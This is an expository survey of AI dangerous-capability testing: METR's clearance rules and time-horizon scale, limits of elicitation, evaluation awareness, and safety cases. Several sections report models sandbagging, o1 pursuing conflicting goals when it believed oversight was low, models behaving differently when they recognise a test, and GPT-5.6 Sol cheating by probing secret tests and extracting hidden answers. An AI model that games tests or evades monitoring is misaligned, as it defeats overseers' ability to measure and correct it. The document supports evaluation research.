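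As of 2024, nobody had measured the detection rate of a dangerous-capability evaluation on a leading model. Testers would need to run the evaluation on models they know have the ability and count how often it detects that ability. Greenblatt and colleagues came closest with their password-locked models, but those models hid ordinary skills such as coding and mathematics, and the researchers had planted the lock themselves. Testers also had to guess how likely a model was to have the ability before they tested it, mostly from what earlier models could do.

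Ordinary statistics can make a clean result look stronger than it is. In the system card for GPT-4.5, OpenAI (2025) calculated confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling the model's attempts at each problem. It warned that this method can make the intervals too narrow, especially when the model almost always fails and has made few attempts. If a model fails all 16 attempts at a hacking puzzle, for example, every resample contains only failures, and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. But 16 straight failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 17%. At that rate, an attacker who tried 12 times would have an 89% chance of succeeding at least once.

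### METR's rule for clearing a model

Under METR's March 2024 protocol, a developer may treat a model as below a danger threshold only if, after repeated runs, the model's entire 95% confidence interval is below that threshold. METR had found that results could vary greatly between runs even with the same agent and prompt and with the model's randomness turned down.

The protocol requires a correction for stopping early because each new look at the data is another chance to clear a model by luck. Suppose a model's true score is exactly at the threshold. A tester who looked once, using a 95% interval, would wrongly clear it about 2.5% of the time. If the tester checked after each of five rounds and stopped at the first favourable interval, the rate would rise to about 7%.

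METR expected readers to ask why 95% confidence was enough when a developer might want to keep the risk of catastrophe below 1%. It answered that a model above the threshold would not necessarily cause a catastrophe, and that a model cleared by luck would probably be only just above it. METR also thought that most of the uncertainty was about where the threshold should be, so moving from 95% to 99% confidence would add little. For abilities with a high potential for catastrophe, it thought much higher confidence might be appropriate.

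This is a good defence of the number, but the interval accounts only for chance, which repeating the tasks reduces. A model that fails every run because its software is broken would still fall below the threshold, with a very tight interval. METR relied on its elicitation procedure to catch these cases.

METR also scored a model by its average success rate, although a single success is enough to prove an ability. It reasoned that most of its tasks were routine steps towards gathering resources and becoming hard to shut down, and that a model that completes each step 10% of the time has almost no chance of completing dozens in a row. Counting a task as passed after one success would also make scores depend more on luck and tempt developers to rerun the test until they got the result they wanted. METR acknowledged that this reasoning does not suit tasks such as building a biological weapon,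 where one success among many attempts matters, but its tasks were mostly not of that kind.

A developer can also cause a false negative through neglect. METR did not consider keeping test tasks secret a high priority, because a developer that wants a low score doesn't need to know the tasks. Most models at the time were trained as chat assistants and would do very badly on long autonomous tasks without proper preparation.

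In the protocol, METR did think it unlikely that keeping, releasing or using a model, or scaling it up fourfold, would carry more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe if the model's score corresponded to tasks that take a person less than an hour. METR was judging that the margin of safety was wide and had not measured the risk.

### METR's verdicts on o1-preview, o1 and GPT-4.5

In the two weeks to 9 September 2024, METR tested o1-mini and two versions of o1-preview, OpenAI's first models trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI's *o1 system card* recorded that month that they did no better on METR's general tasks than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best public model. METR still reported that it "could not confidently upper-bound" the models' abilities, because they planned and reasoned well and a little work on the agent software had improved their results substantially. Many of the remaining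 failures also looked fixable, and METR judged that only a small proportion of o1-preview's failures reflected fundamental limits of the model.

METR had a similar experience with an early version of OpenAI's o1. In a simple agent program, it did worse than an older public model from a competitor. METR then adapted the program, partly by having the agent choose among six actions at each step, and o1 did about as well as people given two hours per task. If METR had reported only the first result, it would have underestimated o1.

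The second result may also have understated o1's abilities. According to the December version of OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024), METR estimated that about 70% of the remaining failures were probably spurious, including failures to use the tools correctly. METR also lacked information about the format in which OpenAI had trained o1 to use tools. For example, if an agent fails 50 of 100 tasks and 70% of those failures are spurious, better software might raise its score from 50 to as much as 85. An interval calculated from the runs would not reflect this possibility, however many runs there were.

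METR published a report on o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in January 2025. By February it was testing GPT-4.5, with seven days' access to an early version. It ran quick experiments with agent software built for o1, and OpenAI shared some of its own results, which helped METR check its findings. GPT-4.5 scored between GPT-4o and o1, with a time horizon of about 30 minutes at a 50% success rate.

The score was low, and the two sets of results agreed. OpenAI's system card still cautioned that outsiders who test a fully trained model can give only "limited safety assurances". Stronger assurances might require testing during development, checking for deliberate underperformance, and allowing for known gaps in elicitation.

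In all three cases, METR had tested at least one version that OpenAI later changed. Such changes can affect scores. A near-final version of o1-preview solved 26.7% of OpenAI's high-school-level hacking puzzles and 2.5% of the professional ones, while the final version solved 43.0% and 7.3%. None of these scores was alarming, but a clean result for an early version is weaker evidence about the version people will use.

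### What METR relied on afterwards

METR's later verdicts drew more on evidence from outside the tests. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in August 2025, it had an AI system review the model's written reasoning, which helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. According to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR also had OpenAI answer an "assurance checklist", which made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading.

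In its November 2025 evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR listed its assumptions, including that OpenAI had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically, and that nobody knew of evidence that directly contradicted METR's main results. Only OpenAI's staff could confirm either point.

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and concluded that it had no robust measurement of the model's capabilities, because the result depended heavily on how METR counted cheating. METR still did not believe that the model would enable fully automated AI research, and it based this view on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. In terms of the arithmetic above, the test had contributed little, so METR relied mainly on what it would have expected without the test. This is reasonable while progress is steady, but it gives little protection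 against a model that departs from the trend.

Published verdicts can also mislead if developers block unfavourable ones, because the public then sees only clean results. METR had signed a confidentiality agreement, so OpenAI could legally have stopped it from sharing conclusions about risk that depended on private information. METR said that OpenAI's review was meant only to check for confidential material and had not changed any conclusions, but it warned the public not to regard the evaluation as formal oversight.

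### Barnett and Thiergart on the limits of testing

Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, argued in December 2024 that many of these problems are fundamental. They separated tests of existing models from forecasts about future ones, and human misuse from harm by a model acting on its own. They thought testers could in principle assess how people could misuse an existing model, but were much more pessimistic about the other cases.

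A misuse test only has to find what an attacker could get the model to do. Testers can have an advantage over attackers because they can use versions of the model that don't refuse requests, and can train it further. They lose this advantage if the developer publishes the weights or someone steals them. Barnett and Thiergart thought testers could probably draw out more of a model's abilities than amateurs could, but perhaps not more than states, whose skill is hard to judge from public information. They added that a state has little reason to spend heavily on drawing out the abilities of a model that can't do more than the state's own experts, unless the model makes an attack much cheaper or allows it on a new scale.

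Forecasting depends on finding a warning sign, an easier ability that appears before the dangerous one. Anthropic's 2023 plan to trigger its tests at one-sixth of the danger level relied on such a sign. Barnett and Thiergart describe ways this could fail. The gap between the two abilities may be so small that the model crosses it between rounds of testing. Both may appear at once, for example because someone discovers a better way to elicit them. Or the warning sign may never appear.

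Their case against upper bounds is that there is no principled way to tell when elicitation is complete. A model may narrowly fail every part of a dangerous task and then learn what it was missing from information in its prompt. They conclude that failing to find an ability is not by itself strong evidence that the model lacks it.

This conclusion is convincing for models near a threshold and less so for models far below one. Testers are much more likely to detect a model's ability to run a complex attack if they also give it simple tasks that any capable attacker could do, so repeated failure on those tasks is fairly strong evidence that the model lacks the ability. The Naptime case shows how far a weak agent program can mislead testers, but it is a single, extreme example. METR's improvements to a competent GPT-4 agent had added little. But the UK institute's experiments with larger token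 budgets showed that testers were still missing a great deal in 2026. The strength of a clean result therefore depends on the detection rate, and Barnett and Thiergart are right that testers have no general way to calculate that rate.

They accepted this in their recommendations and asked developers to set thresholds much lower than reliable tests would require. If a test triggers, developers should stop until they can make a principled case for continuing. They expected companies to come under pressure to argue that the science of evaluation was too young to justify stopping. They also wanted outside auditors to have the same access to models as developers, and admitted that they had no adequate answer for what should replace evaluations.

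### Models that recognise a test

Barnett and Thiergart worried most about sandbagging, in which a model fails a test on purpose. To sandbag, a model must be able to tell that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. It must also have some reason to score badly and be able to fail convincingly.

Deliberate underperformance is worse than other causes of false negatives because it can affect every test at once. In the earlier example, 200 of the 1,000 models have the dangerous ability. If 20 of those 200 hid it whenever they recognised a test, they would come out clean along with the 800 harmless models, even if testers ran enough good tests to catch the other 180. About 2.4% of the clean results would then be false, and more tests of the same kind would not reduce that share.

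Evaluation awareness can also distort tests of behaviour. A model that recognises a test of honesty may be more honest than usual. It may also behave worse, because it concludes that nothing in a simulation has real consequences. In 2024, Apollo Research gave o1 a goal that conflicted with its developers' goals. In 37% of scenarios, o1 followed the developers' goals when it believed it was being evaluated, then switched to the conflicting goal when it believed it was in use with little oversight. The scenarios were artificial, and Apollo did not expect o1's scheming to lead to catastrophe.

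### How often models notice

The first measurements came from models' written reasoning. Apollo Research's *Claude Sonnet 3.7 (often) knows when it’s in alignment evaluations* (2025) describes a test of whether a model would sandbag. The model answered ten multiple-choice questions and learned from a document that its developers hoped it would do badly and would make it unlearn what it knew if it did too well. In up to 33% of runs of one version of this test, Claude Sonnet 3.7 mentioned in its reasoning that it was being evaluated. Apollo found such mentions in 1% of runs or fewer for models that did not reason in writing, including GPT-4.5, but warned that these models might be aware of the evaluation without mentioning it.

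Apollo also showed models transcripts of its tests and asked why the conversation took place. Sonnet 3.7 almost always recognised the alignment tests, although small changes in formatting could alter the results. But in tests of covert subversion, its reasoning never identified the specific misbehaviour Apollo was looking for.

*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025), a talk by Apollo's head, reports that the share of runs in which an experimental OpenAI model showed awareness of being tested rose from 2% early in one stage of training to 20.6% later. In another experiment, awareness still increased after researchers removed training examples that showed it. Hobbhahn took this as a sign that awareness would emerge by default in models trained with reinforcement learning, rather than through one company's mistake.

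In autumn 2025 Anthropic, Apollo Research and the UK institute all found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was much better at recognising tests than earlier models, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*. Anthropic's system card, as cited in *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), reported that the rate at which the model mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. The 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.7 gave a rate of roughly 9% in one alignment evaluation, according to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026). These figures don't show that newer models notice less, because they come from different tests and a model can notice a test without writing it down.

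Li and colleagues avoided this problem by asking models directly. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models which were which. They scored each model by the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would give 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors. An earlier benchmark by Needham and colleagues, with 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, found scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agent tasks. The two results are not directly comparable, because Li and colleagues changed both the transcripts and the questions.

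Li and colleagues found that such scores depend on details that seem unimportant. All the models tended to rate conversations with Claude as more realistic than those with other companies' models. Differences in which model had written the real conversations accounted for 11.25% of the variation in ratings and could change the ranking of models. Questions chosen for one model could also work badly on another, so the researchers chose questions separately for each. They measured how well a model can spot a test when asked to look for one, but a model in an actual evaluation has to think of the possibility by itself.

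### Whether awareness changes what models do

The best evidence that awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour comes from experiments in which researchers altered that awareness. Hobbhahn described one that Apollo ran with OpenAI. When researchers removed passages from a model's reasoning that noted it was being tested, the model misbehaved covertly more often. When they inserted such passages into reasoning that lacked them, it did so less often. Neither change accounted for all of the misbehaviour, perhaps because removing the visible passages leaves some awareness in place.

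Anthropic's researchers obtained a consistent result with Claude Sonnet 4.5. When they suppressed some of its internal signals associated with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned less often that it was being tested and misbehaved more. Hobbhahn thought questions about cause and effect remained, since suppressing a signal may also change other things.

These experiments concern misbehaviour, and there is much less evidence that models hide dangerous abilities of their own accord. Apollo thought this unlikely for March 2025 models, and METR reached a similar view of GPT-5 that August. The documented false negatives in capability tests, such as o1's first score, came from poor tools and too little effort by testers. Deliberate underperformance is a more serious problem for the future, because the usual remedies for a poor score depend on the model trying.

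### How far detection works

Testers can check whether a model is aware of being tested by reading its reasoning, questioning it, or examining its internal signals. Apollo automated the first method by having another model search transcripts for mentions of a test and quote them. From a quick check of a small number of transcripts, it estimated that false alarms were below 1% in its main set of tests. But this method finds only what a model writes down. Hobbhahn asked how far testers should trust the other 80% of runs if 20% mention a test.

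Questioning a model may suggest the answer, and it relies on the model to answer truthfully. Internal signals do not depend on what the model writes. Li and colleagues cite research that used simple statistical tools to detect awareness in the internal activity of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. Outside testers can seldom use this method on leading models because they rarely have access to the models' internals.

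Even a complete record of a model's reasoning may be hard to interpret. OpenAI found that late in one training run, a model sometimes reasoned so elaborately about how it was being judged that researchers struggled to tell whether it thought it was in a test. A model can also correctly recognise a test of its alignment but misjudge what the test rewards. For example, it might follow a dangerous instruction because it thinks the test rewards obedience.

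More realistic tests are the obvious remedy, but building them has become slow. Hobbhahn described a test that required one of OpenAI's o4-mini models to believe it had a successor. The model insisted that o4 and o5 did not exist and that the next model had to be GPT-5, so Apollo had to rewrite the scenario around its mistaken beliefs. Hobbhahn worried that any attempt to reduce models' awareness of being tested might only make that awareness harder to detect.

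Fine-tuning can reveal some hidden abilities, as the password experiments showed. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this might work for known security flaws, but not for attacks that no human has thought of.

*The Evaluation Differential* proposes narrowing safety claims. Testers would compare a model's behaviour on the same task when it recognises a test and when the task looks like ordinary use. If the behaviour differs, they would limit any safety claim to the conditions they had tested. The comparison still requires a version of the task that the model does not recognise as a test, and that is becoming harder to build.

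GPT-5.6 Sol's faults included cheating and concealing misbehaviour, but METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported them, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse ones. METR could become more concerned if later models showed far fewer faults, since they might have learned to avoid detection. It thought that ordinary pre-release tests could not settle whether this had happened, because evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* proposes examining incidents inside AI companies and asking whether training may be suppressing evidence of worse misalignment.

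## Building a scale for autonomous ability

A test that finds no dangerous ability is more reassuring for a model far below a danger threshold than for one just under it, so testers need to know how far below the threshold a model is. In March 2024, METR proposed measuring this with a continuous score for how much an AI agent can do on its own. A year later, METR turned the score into the time horizon, usually given as the length of task that a model completes half the time.

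### Why METR wanted a score

Anthropic's 2023 replication trigger was a 50% pass mark on a list of tasks. A developer that records only whether a model passed can't tell how close a failing model came. METR wanted a number that rises evenly with ability, so that developers could learn how the score grows with computing power, forecast the effect of the next training run, and state a safety buffer in the same unit as the threshold. The score would also show how close a company was to needing safeguards.

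Suppose a model scores 15 minutes, and its successor, trained with four times the effective compute, scores 30. If the pattern holds, a developer with a four-hour threshold can expect its models to reach it after about three more fourfold increases in effective compute. A pass/fail test set at four hours would fail both models and give no warning until a model passed.

METR also wanted to add new tasks without resetting every threshold. If the score were the share of tasks completed, adding hard tasks would lower it even though the model had not changed. METR therefore grouped tasks by difficulty and gave each group the same weight.

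### Computing the 2024 score

METR measured difficulty by how long a task takes a person. Level 0 covers tasks that take one to four minutes, and tasks at each later level take four times as long as those at the level before. Level 1 includes small debugging problems, and level 4 includes replicating a machine-learning paper. The example for level 6 is finding a weakness in a network, writing a worm to exploit it and turning the network into a botnet, a group of hijacked computers.

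Testers average repeated runs to get a success rate for each task, then average those rates within each level. They add the seven level averages to get a total, L, and convert it into a horizon of H = 4^L / 60 hours.

If an agent completes every task on levels 0, 1 and 2 and none above them, L is 3 and H is 4³ = 64 minutes, which is where level 3 begins. Real agents' success rates fall gradually as tasks get longer, and for them H is the length at which failures on shorter tasks balance successes on longer ones.

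METR published some invented profiles to give a feel for the number. Two of them look like this:

| Level | Time a person needs | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1–4 minutes | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4–15 minutes | 0.94 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 15–60 minutes | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 1–4 hours | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 4–16 hours | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 16–64 hours | 0 | 0.3 |
| 6 | 64–256 hours | 0 | 0.2 |
| Total L | | 3.34 | 3.7 |
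| Horizon H | | 1.7 hours | 2.8 hours |

For agent A, 4^3.34 is about 103 minutes, or 1.7 hours. For agent B, 4^3.7 is about 169 minutes, or 2.8 hours.

Agent A is dependable on short tasks but never finishes anything that takes a person more than 16 hours. Agent B fails three in ten tasks that take a person several minutes, yet completes one in five of the longest. Their horizons differ only a little, but someone worried about botnets should be far more concerned about B. METR treated a profile like B's as a warning that something had gone wrong in the testing, and told testers to assume that the total was misleading.

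The formula also gives equal weight to gains at every level. Raising the success rate by ten percentage points increases the horizon by about 15%, whether the tasks take a few minutes or a month. METR had only one or two tasks on the top two levels. If a level contains a single task, an agent that goes from always failing it to always completing it quadruples its horizon.

METR acknowledged that human time is "not a great metric" of how hard a task is for a model or how dangerous the ability is, and that nobody had checked whether the score rose smoothly with computing power. It chose human time because testers can measure it fairly objectively and compare its cost with the cost of running a model. If models fail mainly because of occasional mistakes, longer tasks should also be harder for them.

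### The one-hour bound

METR was willing to defend only one bound, a horizon of one hour, below which it thought a risk of catastrophe above 0.1% was unlikely. The 0.1% came from an example in which each company may impose a risk of less than 1% over its lifetime, so the next few rounds of scaling have to stay well below that. METR did not recommend the figure and noted that most industries tolerate much less risk.

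Models passed the one-hour mark in about a year. METR added OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to its published measurements on 16 April 2025, and o3's horizon was 1 hour 32 minutes, according to figures that the forum commenter tdko collected. GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes that August. By then METR was calculating the horizon from a fitted curve and with a different set of tasks, so these figures don't show exactly when a model first crossed the 2024 line. Crossing it didn't make a model dangerous, but the only reassurance METR had offered based on the score alone no longer applied to the leading models.

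### Getting a signal from failed tasks

Most agents in 2024 failed the hardest tasks, and a score of zero doesn't show whether an agent was close to succeeding. Google DeepMind's March 2024 evaluations of its Gemini models covered persuasion and deception, cyber-offence, self-proliferation and models' ability to reason about themselves. DeepMind found no strong dangerous abilities but some early warning signs. For long tasks that the agents could not finish, it used two methods to estimate how close they came to finishing.

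One method was to divide a task into milestones and test the agent on each, starting from a point where the earlier ones were already complete. Suppose an agent manages four milestones 50%, 20%, 50% and 10% of the time. Multiplying these gives a 0.5% chance of completing the whole task. A tester who ran the whole task 100 times would have about a 60% chance of seeing no success, while 20 runs of each milestone would probably show some ability at every step. The estimate assumes that the agent follows the route the testers laid out, so it may be too low for an agent that would have found a different one.

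The other method was to let an expert steer the agent. At each step the agent proposes several possible actions, and the expert picks the best. If the agent succeeds with this help, it was able to produce every action it needed but couldn't reliably choose among them. DeepMind measured the help in bits, the unit that a forum reader had suggested to Apollo Research for measuring the power of a search. Choosing one of eight options supplies at most three bits, so five choices supply at most 15. If only one option in eight would have worked each time, an agent choosing at random would make all five choices correctly about once in 33,000 attempts. Often several options would have worked, which makes the agent's real chance much better.

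Both methods can show progress before an agent completes any task, which makes them useful for early warning. They also take a lot of skilled human work, since an expert has to write a model solution or follow the whole run, and the results depend on how good that expert is.

### The time horizon of 2025

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, replaced METR's sum of levels with a curve. The current procedure, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes, has four steps:

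1. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can. The tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and software can grade them automatically. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so that one very slow person counts for less. Times of one, two and four hours give two hours.
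2. It runs the agent six times on each task.
3. It fits a logistic curve to the results, with the logarithm of human time as the measure of difficulty. If h is the horizon and t the length of a task, the predicted chance of success is 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), where β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.
4. It finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and does the same for 80%.

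METR originally estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80% success, which implies a β of about 0.8. On that curve, the model would complete an eight-hour task roughly a quarter of the time.

Reporting two points on the curve recovers some of the information lost in the 2024 score. Agents A and B above both succeed half the time on tasks of one to four hours, so their 50% horizons would be similar. But A succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of 15 to 60 minutes, while B succeeds only 70% of the time on even shorter tasks of 4 to 15 minutes.

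A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always completed about a third, always failed about a third and had mixed results on the rest. METR likens its human times to those of a new hire or a freelancer, because someone who already knew the project would be faster.

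The time horizon became popular because of its trend. From 2019 to early 2025 it doubled about every seven months, a roughly 3.3-fold rise each year, and an exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line. METR had wanted a number that people could forecast with, and people used it that way. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called the time horizon the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AIs.

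### The 2026 version and the end of the scale

In January 2026, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228. Its estimate of the doubling time of models' time horizons since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, which implies a seventeenfold rise each year instead of a tenfold one. The models had not changed, but on the larger set the estimated time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, to about three and a half hours. METR thought the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty. This undercuts its hope in 2024 that testers could add tasks without disturbing the scores.

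Human completion times also became harder to get. METR had measured them for only five of the 31 long tasks in the new set, and the others relied on estimates. Paying several professionals to spend a week or a month on one task is expensive, and some of them will fail.

The forecasts went wrong quickly too. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a post by a member of METR's staff, recalls a forecast made when the best measured horizon was about five hours. It put the leading horizon at 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a range of 15 to 40. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after its predecessor, reached about 12 hours in February. The scale was useful here because it made the forecast precise enough for the error to be clear.

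By then METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described the expanded task set as "nearly saturated", meaning that models solved so much of it that it could hardly tell them apart. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Tests of biology and hacking skills were becoming saturated too. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June, agents could already do some much longer jobs, such as rebuilding complex programs without seeing the source code, which would take people weeks, but they were significantly weaker where a task needed strategic judgement.

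### How far apart the marks are

METR had asked for an evenly spaced metric. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) checked the spacing by refitting the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the models barely rose between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and tasks that take about 30. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A developer that measured a 3-minute horizon in 2024 would have appeared to have a twentyfold margin below METR's one-hour bound, but its actual margin would have been much smaller.

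Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, goes further and argues that no measure of AI ability has equal steps like those of the Celsius scale, so nobody can say whether ability is growing exponentially. This objection matters more for forecasts and safety buffers, which depend on the spacing between scores, than for a rule that requires added safeguards at a certain score, which only needs the scale to rank models correctly.

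METR's time-horizon trend is more robust than its estimates for individual models. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis allowing for uncertainty in the human times, which METR treats as exact, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. Accounting for people who tried a task and failed raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error in the human times, as large as the differences between people, would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also change if the people METR timed were stronger on harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this. A staff member's note for METR (2026) gives error bars of about a factor of two each way, and wider ones for the newest models. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from under 2 hours to over 20, which would make a commitment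 to act at, say, eight hours very hard to apply.

Differences between kinds of work are even larger than the error bars. With the same method, horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google had published on work inside their own companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Part of that gap may come from the extrapolation, which converted scores on another index into horizons. But METR itself had warned that its tasks are cleaner than real jobs, and that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole piece of work than when an automatic check scores it.

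### Cheating and the GPT-5.6 Sol measurement

An automatic check can also reward an agent for getting round the task. METR calls it cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. METR had already detected many such cases by the time it evaluated GPT-5 in 2025 (*Progress Report*, 2025).

By June 2026 cheating was common enough to decide the result. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested in its simple agent program. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the secret tests contained. In another it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

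| How METR counted the cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The lowest and highest estimates differ by a factor of about 24. At METR's 89-day doubling time, that is more than a year of progress.

None of the three methods is clearly right. Counting a cheating run as a failure can understate the model's ability, because it might also have been able to do the task honestly. Counting the run as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for a high score, and the top of the interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR also thought the wording of the prompts and task instructions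 could affect how often a model cheats, so some of the result may come from the test itself.

The usual method gives a model no credit for cheating, which produces the lowest estimate of what the model can do. That makes the method less cautious as a safety test, even though it looks strict. An agent that finds and exploits an unexpected flaw in its environment has also shown a skill relevant to cyberattacks. A single time horizon can't separate that skill from the ability to finish long software projects.

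### Measurements since September 2026

In September METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before its release and asked the narrower question of whether using the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR had ten business days of access and used five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget and a test of reasoning about conceptual arguments. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the company's internal measures did not show that AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development, and that external testing was consistent with this. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, but METR signed off on the final text.

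In November METR updated its plot in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose title also describes these abilities as "getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, describes the new tasks as far longer and more open-ended than the old ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially. But METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by models useful, and the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The same article mentions a heavily redacted METR study from earlier that month suggesting that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic.

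METR has also begun to measure acceleration directly. Its earlier trials compared software developers working with and without AI, but became unreliable when some developers declined to take part or held back work they expected AI to speed up. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids this by giving everyone a model. Participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster and were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level the Opus group reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot covers one task with an easily measured goal, and it compares only two models, so it can't show how much faster either group was than people working without AI.

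## Turning results into an argument: stated assumptions and safety cases

A time horizon of 11 hours, or a score of 40% on a set of hacking puzzles, describes what a model did on particular tasks with particular software. A company deciding whether to release the model needs a different kind of claim, such as that nobody will be able to use it to carry out a serious cyberattack in the next six months. In 2024 testers had no theory for getting from a score to such a claim, so they could not say which conclusions a score supported, how long those conclusions would hold or under what conditions. A low score is less reassuring, for instance, if the developer publishes the model's weights.

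Some researchers responded by writing out the missing steps as assumptions that others could check. Other researchers looked for patterns that would let testers predict how a model would do on tasks it had not yet tried.

### The assumptions behind a clean result

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, started from an inference that developers were already making. If testers cannot get a model to do well on their tasks, the model probably lacks dangerous abilities and is safe to release. For a model that already exists, they thought this inference needed three assumptions:

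- Testers have considered every route to harm that matters, including routes that only the model would find.
- A model that fails the test tasks cannot do the dangerous one. This is false if there is another way to do the dangerous task that doesn't need the tested skill.
- Testers have brought out enough of the model's ability.

These assumptions restate the problems of coverage, validity and elicitation as premises of an argument. As in their paper on the limits of testing, Barnett and Thiergart were more hopeful about misuse by people, where they thought a developer might be able to justify all three. For a model acting on its own, they did not see how anyone could show that the tasks were valid or the elicitation complete, because the model might succeed in ways no human would.

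A claim that the next model will also be safe needs more. Besides versions of the same three assumptions, it needs four about prediction:

| Assumption | Barnett and Thiergart's view in 2024 |
|---|---|
| A warning sign always comes before the dangerous ability | Sometimes likely, since a model will probably learn basic programming before it can write complicated code with a back door, but nobody could rigorously justify it |
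| The gap between the two is wide enough for testers to notice the sign in time | Nobody could predict the size of the gap, or whether there would be one |
| Evaluators track everything that makes models better, including data and algorithms as well as computing power | Feasible, especially if the law requires developers to report honestly |
| Forecasts of ability are accurate | Forecasters had no track record, and models might become dangerous before they could build one |

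Barnett and Thiergart proposed that regulators require developers to publish the assumptions behind their tests and justify each one, leaving out anything that would give attackers ideas. Outside experts would then judge the justifications. Development would stop if tests showed a high enough probability of danger, or if the developer didn't list its assumptions or couldn't defend them. They still wanted companies to run tests that rest on assumptions the companies couldn't justify, because the results are informative, but not to cite those results as proof of safety.

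Barnett and Thiergart themselves say that nobody could justify several of these assumptions for autonomous models. A regulator that strictly applied the second ground for stopping in 2024 would therefore have halted work on every model it considered high-risk. It would also have needed a way to identify those models without relying on the tests in question.

Declaring assumptions is far less burdensome than halting, and testers have begun to do it without a law requiring it. METR published a checklist for GPT-5 and a list of assumptions for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

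### Safety cases

A safety case turns a list of assumptions into a complete argument. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a structured rationale that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe if its developer deploys it in a specific setting. Six British industries already used the method. In the paper's version, the developer argues that the probability of catastrophe is below some threshold, such as 0.1%, over a set period called the deployment window. Extending the window requires another assessment. A safety case therefore has to state its conditions and expiry date, which a score alone does not include.

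Clymer and colleagues sorted the arguments by comparing the AI system to a robber who might steal a diamond. One could argue that the robber is an infant who can't steal it (inability), that he is in jail (control), that he doesn't steal (trustworthiness), or that the head of the security service vouches for the diamond's safety (deference). Dangerous-capability evaluations mainly support inability arguments. Clymer and colleagues rated these evaluations strong on practicality and on the confidence they could provide, but weak on scalability, because a model that could automate half of all cognitive work, for example, would probably have some of the dangerous abilities. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) reached the same view and warned that the stakes will be higher by the time developers need the other arguments, and that nobody had yet tested those arguments in the real world.

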